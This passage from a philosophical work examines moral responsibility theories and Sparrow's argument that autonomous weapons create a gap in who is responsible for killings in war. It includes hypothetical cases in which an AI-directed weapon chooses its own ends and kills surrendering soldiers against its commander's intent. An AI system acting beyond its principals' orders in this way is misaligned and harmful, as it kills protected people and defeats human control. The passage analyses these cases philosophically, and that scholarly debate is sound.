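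The case of a serial killer's mother raises more problems for Smith. She judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop loving him. Shoemaker thinks that such love does not rest on reasons, so it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, even though it shows who she is.

Smith doubts that the mother's love for her son is independent of reasons. A mother who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it. Smith thinks love responds to a shared history, which people usually point to when they have to defend their attachments. Shoemaker replies that the history probably just explains the love, and Smith admits she can't prove otherwise. She also considers the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people often make up justifications for their moral attitudes afterwards, but she thinks quick, unconscious reactions may themselves contain judgements.

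The adoption example doesn't settle the matter, because an attitude can depend on a history that the person does not treat as a reason. A man may fear dogs only because one bit him as a child, without thinking that the bite justifies his fear. For Smith's answer to work, the mother has to see her years with her son as counting in favour of loving him. Some mothers probably do, but others love their sons without seeing those years as a reason to.

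Hubbs defends Smith without claiming that the mother has reasons for her love. He draws on G. E. M. Anscombe's observation that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when it has no answer. In one of her examples, a petty thief says he just felt like stealing something. He offers no justification, but he accepts that he stole it and that the question is fair. In another, a man pumps water into a house after somebody has poisoned it. If we ask him why he is pumping poison, he can reject the question because he didn't know he was doing so. Hubbs concludes that an answerable person must either defend what she did or disavow it. The thief can disavow the theft by admitting that nothing justified it, and the mother can likewise admit that nothing justifies her love.

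A mother asked why she loves her son might say, "I don't need a reason to love my son." That reply makes sense, and it doesn't concede that her love is unjustified. A thief who said he needed no reason to steal would only make things worse. So Hubbs seems right about acts like theft, and Shoemaker may well be right about some kinds of love. Killing is like theft in this respect, because someone who kills for no reason is just as open to the question "Why?" as someone who kills for a bad one.

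Smith has another objection that does not depend on how mothers love. Even if some attitudes are attributable to people who can't answer for them, she asks, why is that a form of responsibility? Shoemaker says that aretaic appraisals go deeper than calling someone tall, because they concern what really explains a person's motives and affect our decisions about whom to deal with and how. Smith replies that obsessive-compulsive disorder fits this description. If a woman can't leave her house because she fears contamination, her disorder explains much of what she does and other people take it into account, but hardly anyone thinks she is responsible for it.

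People also stop using ordinary moral words for someone when they learn of a condition like severe OCD. Suppose Bill is in hospital after a terrible accident and Joe never visits him. An acquaintance calls Joe a coward, but takes it back on learning that Joe has severe OCD. Smith thinks this is because "coward" applies only to someone who can answer for his attitudes.

Another explanation favours Shoemaker. The acquaintance may have learned that a compulsion, not cowardice or indifference to Bill, kept Joe away. In that case he is withdrawing the attribution itself, and it doesn't follow that attributing cowardice presupposes answerability. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), supports this reading. According to a review by Talbert (2016), Shoemaker holds there that merely compulsive behaviour is not attributable to a person if it doesn't reflect what she cares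 about. Some obsessions do reflect what a person cares about, such as scrupulosity, a disorder in which people worry obsessively about doing wrong.

OCD is also a problem for Smith's own theory. The woman who fears contamination appears to judge that the world outside is dangerous, so on Smith's theory she should be answerable for the fear. Smith calls this "a serious concern" and says she would try to show that the fear lacks the right connection to judgement. Without that argument, we can't use the example to decide between Smith and Shoemaker.

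### Carnations and affairs

Shoemaker distinguishes answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In Anniversary, Martha hints more strongly each year at the present she would like, but George always brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day. In Cheating, she finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker infers that she holds him responsible in two different senses. In Anniversary, George is answerable for disappointing her hopes, and she blames him privately, without resentment. In Cheating, he is accountable for violating the minimal demands of their marriage, and she wants to retaliate.

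Smith thinks that George is responsible in the same sense in both cases and has simply done something much worse in Cheating. She changes Anniversary so that Martha finally loses patience and asks him, with obvious resentment, why he bothers with carnations when she doesn't like them. Martha now seems to be holding him to account. But George is the same man doing the same thing, so her outburst can't have given him a new kind of responsibility. For Smith, the seriousness of the failing, their relationship, and perhaps Martha's own moral standing affect how severely she may respond, but not whether he is responsible.

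Smith successfully answers the argument from the two stories. Shoemaker could reply that the kind of demand George violated is what matters, whatever Martha does about it. But that would show only that George broke a more important rule. To show that there are two kinds of responsibility, Shoemaker needs examples of people who meet the conditions for one kind but not the other.

Sanctions are a more promising basis for the distinction, because Watson argued that people must have a fair chance to avoid them. Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, allows that such a chance may be necessary for the rewards and punishments given by courts and other institutions, but denies that resentment requires it. In her reply to Shoemaker, she also grants that if being responsible meant deserving eternal damnation, the conditions would be much stricter, and that this might even be a separate conception of responsibility.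 It is hard to see why stricter conditions should apply to damnation or prison but not to a blow from a golf club. Rudy-Hiller, in *It’s (almost) all about desert*, argues that the most basic dispute about moral responsibility concerns the role of deserved harm. That seems right here, because Smith's single scale of responses is plausible for disappointment and reproach but less plausible when the response is to hurt someone.

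### Shoemaker's later view

In his 2015 book, Shoemaker described people who are responsible in one sense and not in another. Talbert explains that, in this account, each kind of responsibility corresponds to something people care about in one another. Attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgement, which she may look back on with pride or regret. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, who respond to it with gratitude or anger.

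Answerability is also more demanding than before. A person must now be able to say why she did something *instead of* not doing it, not just what she saw in it, so she must be able to see the reasons against it. A psychopath who can't see other people's interests as reasons is therefore not fully answerable for ignoring them, although his cruelty still merits disdain. Shoemaker thinks it may be unfair to criticise the judgement of some people with mild intellectual disabilities but fair to demand that they feel what they have done, which would make them accountable without being answerable. He also suggests that some autistic people are answerable but not accountable, because they can compare reasons well but have difficulty with empathy. Someone who acts on a whim may show a lack of regard for others that isn't part of her character.

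These cases support Shoemaker better than the George and Martha example did, because they depend on differences between people's capacities. He also now thinks that anger is a fitting response to slights, which need not be wrongs. George's carnations might well count as a slight. If so, we would not need a different kind of responsibility to explain why Martha's outburst in Smith's version is fitting.

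Talbert objects to the role of communication in Shoemaker's theory. Shoemaker thinks that the anger involved in accountability is a demand that the offender appreciate what he has done, so it is out of place towards a psychopath, who can't. But people are angry with the dead, and with committed torturers who will never listen, and this anger doesn't seem misplaced. Shoemaker might say that the torturer has a dormant capacity for empathy. Talbert replies that people who blame the torturer often know they won't make him understand, so their anger may not be an attempt to. If Talbert is right, at least one kind of angry blame does not require accountability in Shoemaker's sense, and the psychopath may be an appropriate target of it.

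### Being blamed and bearing the cost

In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) draws a different distinction from Shoemaker's, between "moral reaction responsibility" and "substantive responsibility". The first, which he used to call responsibility as attributability, concerns when blame and similar reactions are appropriate. The second concerns what people can claim from one another and which burdens they must bear, given the choices they had.

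Scanlon's best-known example of substantive responsibility involves the removal of hazardous waste from a town. Officials fence off the site and warn people to stay indoors. One woman, whom later writers call Curious, hears the warning but goes to look at the waste out of curiosity and damages her health. Scanlon thinks that she has no complaint against the officials, because they gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm. Walker, a man who never received the warning, does have a complaint. It doesn't follow that Curious is a bad person, or that she must pay her own medical bills. Stemplowska points out in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* that she may have a claim to help on other grounds.

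Scanlon's explanation is that people in general have reason to want such a warning. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve objects that the warning did nothing for Curious, since it aroused her curiosity. He agrees that preventing the harm to Walker should take priority, but he thinks Scanlon hasn't explained why.

In the patrol case, an army could require whoever releases autonomous weapons to pay for any civilian property the weapons destroy. A commander who took the post knowing this rule might have no complaint about paying for the farmer's truck. But her paying would not make the strike reflect her judgement, so an army can't satisfy the attribution requirement just by naming someone to pay.

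Scanlon has also moved some way from Smith's unified account. He now sees no point in arguing about what blame really is, and prefers to ask what each reaction requires. He still denies that blame in general requires control, but allows that some forms of blame worth caring about may require it. There could then be several kinds of moral responsibility, though not necessarily Shoemaker's three.

### Answering for an act and being liable for it

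In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the legal philosopher Antony Duff separates responsibility, which he understands as answerability, from liability. This distinction bears more directly on lawful killing. He illustrates it in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a driver tells you that he drove into it. You shouldn't blame him yet, but you can expect him to explain himself, and you can criticise him if he just shrugs and walks off. He might have swerved to avoid a small boy, which would justify what he did, or his steering might have failed although he had maintained his car conscientiously, which would excuse him. Either way, he admits that he damaged your car and gives you an answer that averts blame. If he had been unconscious at the wheel after an unforeseeable fit, he would instead be denying that he had anything to answer for.

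A criminal trial has the same two stages. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant committed the offence, for example that he intentionally wounded someone. He must then answer for it, and is liable to conviction if he has no answer. If he can point to evidence that he acted in self-defence, and the prosecution can't prove that he didn't, the court acquits him, but he still had the wounding to answer for.

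Duff thinks people are morally answerable even for harm they cause by a blameless accident, whereas Smith's answerability requires a connection to the person's judgements, which an accident may lack. So Duff gives authorship some moral importance even where the act expresses nothing. But he holds that people are answerable to those with the standing to call them to account, while Smith's "in principle" covers cases where nobody has that standing. Duff (2019) returned to the subject in a chapter. In its abstract, published under the title *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, he rejects Shoemaker's view and presents answerability as working analogously in morality and law. He adds that those who hold someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer.

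Duff's account of self-defence is a useful model for attack A, with one difference. Duff says that people answer for acts that are presumptively wrong, and killing an enemy soldier in battle is ordinarily not an offence, so the commander would have no charge to answer in court. Morally, though, even a lawful killing seems to need an explanation. If someone asked a soldier why he had killed a man, he could answer that the man was an enemy soldier attacking his country, but it would be very odd to reply that there was nothing to explain.

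### Attack A on the two views

In attack A, a weapon kills the crew of an enemy armoured car that the commander never knew was there. If Smith is right, attributability without answerability is not responsibility. So if the attribution requirement is meant to ensure that a human is responsible for every killing, it must require that, for each killing, there is a human who can give reasons for it.

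The commander seems to be answerable for killing the crew. If someone asks why she did it, she can say that they were enemy soldiers on their way to the front and that stopping such vehicles was worth the risk to civilians. The crew can't ask her, and her superiors may not want to, but the question still makes sense. Even if she had died an hour later, the killing would still have been one that a human was answerable for.

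But her reasons are about armed military vehicles in that area during those two hours. If someone asks why she killed *this* crew, she can only say that their vehicle fitted the description. A gunner who fired at the first armoured car he saw might have no better reason for choosing that one, but he did decide to fire at it. So attack A meets Smith's version of the requirement only if a judgement about a kind of target makes the commander answerable for each killing that results.

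Suppose instead that a clerk releases the weapons by accident, thinking he is running a diagnostic test, and the same crew dies. He may have to answer for carelessness, but if someone asks why he killed them, he can reject the question, as the man at the pump could. If nobody else decided to release the weapons, no human is answerable for the killing in Smith's sense, so the killing violates her version of the requirement.

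If Shoemaker is right, there are three possible requirements. One is that every killing must express some human's character. Attack A may express the commander's commitment to defending her country, or her willingness to kill people she can't see. But a commander who despised the enemy and enjoyed killing them would satisfy this requirement at least as well. It is hard to see why it would be morally better for the crew to be killed out of contempt than by an honest mistake.

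Another possible requirement is that a human be answerable for every killing. On Shoemaker's later view, a person is answerable only if they can weigh the reasons for a strike against the reasons for holding fire, and can see the crew's lives as a reason not to strike. The commander meets this condition, again provided that her general judgement covers the particular killing, but a psychopath in her place might not.

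The remaining possibility is that a human must be accountable for every killing. In attack A, the commander has broken no demand and has not slighted the crew, so no one should sanction her. If the requirement were that someone deserve sanctions, every fully justified killing would violate it. A more sensible version would require only someone whom others *could* hold to account if the killing turned out to be wrong. The commander is such a person, but this version makes the possibility of sanctions central again, whereas the attribution requirement was meant to apply whether or not anyone may be punished.

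On either view, then, the requirement is most plausible if it demands that a human be answerable for every killing. A defender could still avoid Smith's conclusion by saying that a human should be the author of every killing for a reason unrelated to responsibility. The clerk would then satisfy the requirement, since he launched the weapons. But the defender would have to explain why it matters that a human pressed the button when he had no idea what it did.

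## Sparrow's requirement that someone be responsible for each death in war

Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for something like the attribution requirement. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He concluded that there may be nobody, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong. But he used the one word "responsible" throughout, and his argument changes a good deal depending on which kind of responsibility he meant.

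### The bombing of a surrendering column

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody gave a confused order. The machine knows what the soldiers are doing and has its own reasons for bombing them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may be avenging other robots that the enemy destroyed.

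The example resembles attack C in the patrol case, where a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. But in C an unforeseeable fault lets the strike go ahead, whereas Sparrow's aircraft decides to strike. He means much more by "autonomous" than the ICRC or the Pentagon does. He thinks that a missile that pursues its target without further help raises no new moral problem. For him, a fully autonomous agent acts from ends that are its own and that it has in some sense chosen. Sparrow asks what would follow if machines were like this, as several writers on artificial intelligence had predicted, but he doesn't claim that they ever will be.

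In the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) distinguished three situations. When an operator flies a drone by remote control, the operator does the killing. When a weapon reacts automatically to its surroundings, we should think of it as a landmine, however clever its computer is, and responsibility lies with whoever laid it, ordered its use or designed it. His argument applies only to the third situation, in which the robot itself decides to kill, and in 2010 he thought no military robot came anywhere near doing so.

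By this classification, the weapons in the patrol case are elaborate landmines, so Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to them. We can add another strike, attack D, in which the commander has released a weapon of the kind Sparrow imagines. It recognises that some soldiers have surrendered, works out that taking them prisoner would slow the advance, and kills them.

### The argument as Sparrow gives it

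Sparrow doesn't number his premises, but they can be set out like this:

1. It is permissible to fight with a weapon only if there is someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon itself decides to kill, the only candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon.
3. Others cannot justly hold the designers and programmers responsible.
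4. Others cannot justly hold the officer responsible.
5. Others cannot justly hold the weapon responsible.
6. So there is nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for these deaths.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Premise 1 has a precedent in the work of the political theorist Michael Walzer. According to Hubbard (2007), in *A Realist Response to Walzer's Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer wrote that there can be no justice in war without "responsible men and women", and that if there are recognisable war crimes there must be recognisable criminals. Walzer had in mind people who deserve blame, whether or not a court could convict them. But he also thought that people in war have many excuses, such as fear, coercion and ignorance, so some violations of people's rights have no guilty party. His claim is therefore weaker than a requirement that someone be responsible for every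 death.

Hubbard objects that hardly anyone but the losers is blamed for crimes in war, and that Walzer himself was reluctant to name the Americans he thought responsible for the war in Vietnam. This is a good reason to doubt that moral theory restrains governments much, but it doesn't refute premise 1, which requires only that others could justly hold someone responsible.

Sparrow makes an allowance much like Walzer's. Accidents happen in war, he says, and sometimes no one could justly be responsible for them. He regards such deaths as regrettable failures to live up to the principles of justice, but he condemns a weapon on this ground only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to identify those responsible for its casualties or to hold them responsible. A freak fault like the one in attack C would therefore not show that the patrol was wrong. The attribution requirement is stricter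 because it applies to every killing, however unusual.

Sparrow gives two reasons for premise 3. If the makers warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. If the system learns from experience, it may make choices its makers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

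Premise 4 is harder to defend, because officers already answer for weapons that go astray. If an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, the officer who decided to fire is responsible, since she accepted that risk. Sparrow agrees that this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, and it fits attack B, where the commander knew the error rate. But if autonomy were only unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be a less reliable one, and armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. Sparrow concludes that autonomy must be a capacity to choose. The officer's orders influence what the machine chooses but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her for the result.

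He admits that the sense in which the machine "could" choose the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious". This is a large gap in the argument, because premise 4 depends on "could" meaning something more here than it does when we say that a shell could hit the wrong target.

An army could avoid the problem by having a human operator approve every strike. Sparrow doubts this would last, because air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link between operator and weapon.

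### Child soldiers

Premises 4 and 5 seem to conflict. If we can't blame the officer because the machine makes its own decisions, we would expect to be able to blame the machine. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how both premises could be true. Children make decisions in battle, and the adults who send them there don't fully control what they do. But children don't understand the full moral significance of killing, so it isn't appropriate to punish them. He thinks robots may likewise become independent enough that their commanders aren't responsible for the killings, without the robots ever becoming responsible themselves.

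Sparrow stresses that unreliability is not the issue, since sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height.

In the interview, Sparrow said that even the person who conscripts the children seems to be responsible for conscripting them rather than for what they do in battle. This is hard to believe. A warlord who arms ten-year-olds and sends them into a village seems at least as responsible for the killings there as one who sends adults, who were better able to refuse. The comparison works better for a child who kills someone his commander told him to spare. (Sparrow doesn't claim that the lack of anyone to blame is the main thing wrong with using child soldiers.)

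### Three demands in one passage

Sparrow's main reason for premise 1 is respect. Citing the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them. But his explanation of what respect requires contains three demands, which correspond to different kinds of responsibility.

One demand is that someone *accept* responsibility for the decision to take the enemy's life. This comes closest to attributability in the thin sense of authorship. An officer who accepts responsibility acknowledges the decision as hers, which she can do truthfully only if she made it, though the decision need not reveal anything about her character. A minister who resigns over killings he knew nothing about may be behaving honourably, but he isn't acknowledging something he did.

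Sparrow's alternative demand is that others be able to *hold* someone responsible, which is accountability. It can be met even when nobody accepts responsibility, for example when a court convicts a murderer who insists to the end that his victims don't matter.

Finally, Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. This is a stronger form of answerability than Angela Smith's, which requires only that someone be open to the question in principle. Sparrow wants the relatives to get an answer, which they seldom have in war. The parents of a soldier killed in an artillery barrage are unlikely to learn who fired the shell, let alone why it fell on that trench. If fighting justly required that relatives know these things, very few battles would qualify. It is more plausible to require that an answer exist, whether or not the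 relatives ever learn it.

Sparrow's discussion of mines shows that one of these demands can be met without the other. In *Killer Robots* he suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because no one takes responsibility for the decision about who does and doesn't get killed. The mine kills whoever steps on it. But in a note he grants that we readily hold the user of an indiscriminate weapon responsible for all the deaths, since we can reasonably expect the user to know that civilians would probably die, and there is no one else we could plausibly hold responsible. So someone is accountable for the deaths a mine causes, although nobody has accepted responsibility for killing those particular people.

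In attack A, the commander likewise made no decision about that particular crew. If accepting responsibility requires a decision about each victim, she has not accepted it, and neither has a minelayer. If a decision about a *kind* of target is enough, a soldier who lays anti-tank mines on a road that only enemy armour uses has accepted responsibility too, and Sparrow's complaint applies only to mines that kill indiscriminately.

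Sparrow also supports premise 1 with two arguments that don't mention respect. He points out that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible for them, and that being unable to prosecute them would have disastrous effects on how people fight. This is a reason to want accountability, but it has no obvious bearing on killings that aren't crimes. He also argues that rules of war, such as the rule that combatants must distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, make sense only if we can say whose conduct they govern. That argument doesn't depend on punishment, but it may not require every death to be attributable to someone, since the rule could govern a commander's decision to release the weapons even if each resulting death isn't attributable to her.

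### Where punishment comes in

Sparrow shows most clearly what kind of responsibility he means when he defends premise 5. He says that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as an appropriate object of blame or praise, and consequently of punishment or reward. So we can hold a machine responsible only if we can make sense of punishing it.

Sparrow considers how we might punish a robot. We could dock its wages, if it earned any, or lock it up, give it electric shocks, or destroy it. But he thinks none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that moves us. If we later found out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it something in return. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person. There would then be little point in sending it to war in place of human soldiers, because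 its death would matter as theirs do.

In Watson's terms, this is a test for accountability. An act can be attributable to an agent that doesn't suffer for it. If the aircraft in Sparrow's example has ends of its own and understands surrender, its bombing of the column might well be callous, even if it can't feel anything. A defender of premise 5 could deny that a machine can have ends or understand surrender, but that would be a different argument from Sparrow's.

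Sparrow allows for crimes that go unpunished. He says in a note that we often can't in practice punish the person responsible for a crime, but that the person is guilty only if it would be *appropriate* to punish them. He adds that if we can't even imagine punishing them, it makes no sense to speak of guilt. The test officer in C2, who deleted the record of the fault, therefore satisfies premise 1, because it would be appropriate to punish him even though no court ever will.

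So Sparrow requires that there be someone it makes sense to punish for a killing, even if no one is actually punished. For a lawful killing like attack A, there must be someone it would have made sense to punish if the killing had been a crime.

Sparrow showed the same concern in his fallback proposal. He said in the interview that if armies do use weapons that make their own decisions, we must hold the commander strictly liable for the deaths, whether or not she was at fault. He worried that this would be unfair. A commander whose soldiers disobey her can show that she took all feasible steps to prevent it, and the moral responsibility then passes to the soldiers. It can't pass to a machine that nobody can hold responsible. Strict liability would give a court someone to punish for attack D, but it wouldn't make the commander the person who decided to kill the prisoners.

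### Punishing the robot after all

Zając's *Punishing Robots* also takes Sparrow's "responsible" to mean liable to punishment, and looks for a solution in punishing the robot itself. Zając accepts that we can't fairly hold programmers or commanders responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. But he thinks the robot's inability to suffer matters much less than Sparrow supposes, because three of the four purposes of punishment don't require suffering. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, and rehabilitate it by reprogramming it.

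It is less obvious how a robot could be deterred. Zając imagines a robot with orders to clear a house of armed opponents without killing more than three unarmed people. If its only aim is to follow these orders, it has a reason to avoid killing even one unarmed person, because each death leaves it fewer options later. The threat of failure deters it although it feels nothing. That leaves only retribution, which Zając thinks is worth little compared with the soldiers' lives that robots might save. He adds that countries often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito.

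Zając notices a flaw in the example. A robot that reaches the last room without having killed any unarmed people no longer has a reason to spare the three inside, and might throw in grenades. He concludes that a human should be able to change the orders along the way. But even a perfect version of the scheme would prevent crimes rather than respond to them. That may be enough if the point of premise 1 is to reduce war crimes, but if the point is to respect the people we kill, reprogramming the robot does little, just as a car company does little to respect the victims of a crash by fixing the brakes on next year's model.

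The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the bolder view that a robot could deserve blame. The robot would need "machine guilt", a painless internal state that registers its wrongdoing and makes it revise how it assesses such situations. It would also have to understand criticism and be able to acknowledge its fault. We could then disable or destroy it in a way that expresses condemnation. This might not strictly be punishment, since it does the robot no serious harm, but the essay maintains it would still show our enemies that we take their lives seriously.

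If so, premise 5 is false, and Sparrow's argument fails as he wrote it. Premise 1 requires only that others can justly hold *someone* responsible, and a blameworthy robot would meet that condition. It would not satisfy the attribution requirement, however, because it isn't human.

### The argument without punishment

Suppose, then, that we remove punishment from Sparrow's argument and keep only attributability. The result is shorter:

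1. Every killing in war must be attributable to a human, whether or not anyone may be punished for it.
2. When a weapon kills for ends of its own, the killing is not attributable to the people who made it or ordered its use.
3. So every killing that a weapon carries out for ends of its own violates the requirement.

Sparrow gave two reasons for not holding the commander responsible, and only one still applies when nobody is proposing to punish her. The one that no longer applies is that it would be unfair to punish her for something she didn't control. It would be just as unfair to punish a careful driver who kills a child, but the driver still killed the child. Being known as the person who killed surrendering soldiers can be a heavy burden, and someone might call that a kind of punishment in itself. This is a reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't show that she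 didn't kill them.

Sparrow's other reason is that an autonomous agent's actions originate in that agent and reflect its own ends. He says in a note that such agents in some sense author their own actions, and that this prevents us from attributing responsibility to others. The new premise 2 rests on this reason, which does not depend on punishment.

Whether anyone can punish the robot is also now irrelevant. Attack D may be fully attributable, but to the weapon rather than to a human. A defender of the new argument therefore has to explain why the killing must be attributable to a human, which Sparrow's original premise did not require. One possible explanation is that a killing by a robot fails to respect the victim's humanity. Sparrow considers this in a later paper, *Robots and respect*, and says that the strongest form of the argument depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing.

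The requirement covers more killings if it doesn't involve punishment. If premise 2 is true, every killing by a weapon would violate it, even if the weapon always decided as a conscientious officer would and so never committed a war crime.

The requirement is also easier to meet, at least if attributability means authorship. Nobody could fairly be punished for attack C. But the weapon in C has no ends of its own, and the commander released it, so nothing in Sparrow's remaining reason prevents the killing from being her doing, as the child's death was the driver's. In attack B, we can now say that she killed the farmer without first settling whether she was careful enough. Of the attacks in the patrol case, only D is still clearly a problem. If attributability means expression instead, the requirement is much harder to meet, because the deaths in B and C need not show anything about what she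 values.

But premise 2 is too strong. A hired killer acts for an end of his own, money, yet the murder is attributable both to him and to the client who paid him. If Sparrow's child assassin kills the intended victim, the adults who sent him can hardly say they had nothing to do with it. Sparrow concedes in the same note that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent brings about. The link to the commander seems to break in attack D because the weapon did something she didn't want. If the same weapon had chosen to strike the armoured car in attack A, as she hoped, the fact that it had ends of its own would not obviously make that killing any less hers.

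In discussing nuclear deterrence, Walzer imagined a computer that would launch missiles automatically if an enemy attacked, so that nobody decided anything between the two attacks. He thought the program's designers, or the leaders who ordered it, would still be responsible for the second attack, because they had planned it and intended it to happen under certain conditions. The commander in attack A also planned for strikes and intended them under certain conditions, but she did not intend attack D under any conditions.

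Even in D, it isn't obvious that the weapon has ends of its own. Sparrow says it needn't represent its reasons internally. An observer might attribute them to it by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires. Internally, the weapon might actually be weighing factors its programmers specified, such as preserving friendly forces or damaging enemy morale. In that case its ends seem to be the army's, which it has balanced badly, and D is much closer to C than it first appeared.

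Sparrow could say he means a weapon that forms its own ends in some deeper sense. Premise 2 would then be more convincing for killings the commander didn't want, although the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders may control even very independent weapons well enough to be responsible for the harm those weapons do. But the more fully the ends belong to the weapon, the harder it is to defend Sparrow's view that it is not a moral agent.

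## Arguments for human authorship that do not depend on punishment

If punishment is not the point, defenders of the attribution requirement need another reason why it matters that a human killed the crew of the armoured car in attack A, the lawful strike. Philosophers have appealed to the respect we owe our enemies, the reasons for which soldiers kill, and a human's ability to hold fire. The agent-regret that a blameless driver feels might also show why authorship matters.

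*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, 2020) calls an objection deontological if it would count against autonomous weapons even when they produced the best results. Attack A is a good test of such objections because there is little to object to in its result.

### Aiming at a person

Thomas Nagel, in *War and Massacre* (1972), tried to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong however much good they would do. He treats fighting someone as a way of relating to him. Whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. An attack must therefore respond to something about its target, such as the threat he poses.

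Nagel argues that you can machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at you and still treat him as a human being. He admits that this may sound paradoxical, but you are aiming at what makes the man dangerous. You could also stop him by shooting his wife and children, who are standing nearby, and capturing him while he is distracted. He would survive, but you would have used people who threatened nobody as a means of getting at him.

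As a rough test, Nagel suggests asking whether you could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say, "It's either you or me." Nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that burning them was necessary to give their government an incentive to surrender.

Attack A does fairly well on this test. The commander could tell the crew that she was attacking them because they were taking an armoured car to the front. She couldn't say anything about them as individuals, but Nagel doesn't require that. On his view, a conscript who drives a tank towards you "with the profoundest regrets" is still a proper target, because he is dangerous. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel is mainly concerned with how an attack treats its victim. A weapon that attacked only armed personnel and military equipment would respond to what people were doing, whether a human or a machine chose the targets.

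Robert Sparrow takes Nagel to require more. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that an attacker must acknowledge the humanity of the people she may kill, including the possibility that they have a right not to be attacked. He thinks this relationship between attacker and target is missing when a robot decides to attack, because in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. In attack A, nobody looked at the armoured car and judged that it was permissible to kill its crew.

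But Sparrow admits that this strong form of the argument works only if the robot itself is the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the crew and the officer who released it. She doesn't know who they are, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away doesn't know who is there either. Someone who lays a mine may not be aiming at any particular person, since nothing yet determines who will step on it. If respect is possible with these weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it would be impossible with autonomous ones.

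A defender could reply that this comparison counts against missiles and mines instead. Sparrow notes that many people already feel uneasy about these weapons, and Nagel wondered whether modern war had become too impersonal for anyone to fight it acceptably. If it has, his principles would lead in practice to pacifism. That position is consistent, but it gives no special reason to object to attack A, since an artillery barrage would be just as bad.

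The more promising reply is that a sufficiently autonomous weapon comes between the commander and the crew in a way that a shell does not. Sparrow suggests that a machine might have enough agency to interfere with the transmission of the commander's intention without being a full moral agent. Skerker and colleagues doubt that anything less than a full moral agent could break the relationship between commander and crew. A full moral agent could itself acknowledge the crew's humanity, so that acknowledgement would not be missing.

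This reply doesn't help much with attack A, because the patrol's weapons have no ends of their own. Sparrow accepts that some autonomous weapons may have no agency and merely transmit the intentions of those who command them. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) says that the weapons of the near future "inherit their goals from us". *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their users' wills from those to which users offload their wills, and argues that even an unsupervised weapon can extend its user's will.

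So the strong form of the respect argument requires that a human be the author of the killing, because only a human can have the right relationship to the crew. Attack A meets this requirement if the commander killed the crew.

### When the means is an insult

In Sparrow's second version of the argument, the commander did kill the crew but disrespected them by using a robot. He compares this to mutilating a corpse, which is wrong, even though the dead man feels nothing, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks that what counts as a disrespectful way of killing does too. Nagel also gave convention a role, remarking that it seems appropriate to punch someone who has insulted you because, in our culture, a punch is an insult as well as an injury.

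Some defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the same missile would kill the crew in the same way if a helicopter pilot fired it. Sparrow persuasively answers that if we call the autonomous weapon the commander's tool in order to make her the killer, we must also treat the whole system, not just the missile, as her means of killing. Choosing that means could then be disrespectful even if the crew suffered no more than if a pilot had fired the missile.

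This version does not support the attribution requirement, however, because the objection applies even when the killing is attributable to the commander. It also does not depend on expression in Watson's sense, since an act's conventional meaning may not match what the agent values. The commander might have chosen the weapon because it was the least likely to hurt civilians, and she might grieve for the crew, but if sending a robot is conventionally an insult, she has still insulted them.

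Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons people usually regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, while autonomous weapons need not be. Sparrow's example of the corpse shows that a practice can be wrong without being cruel. But his argument still depends on whether people regard killing by robot as an insult, and he cites their hostility to such weapons as evidence that they do.

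### What people think of machine strikes

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz reported three survey studies of how people judge humans and machines that face the same decision. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would endanger a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack.

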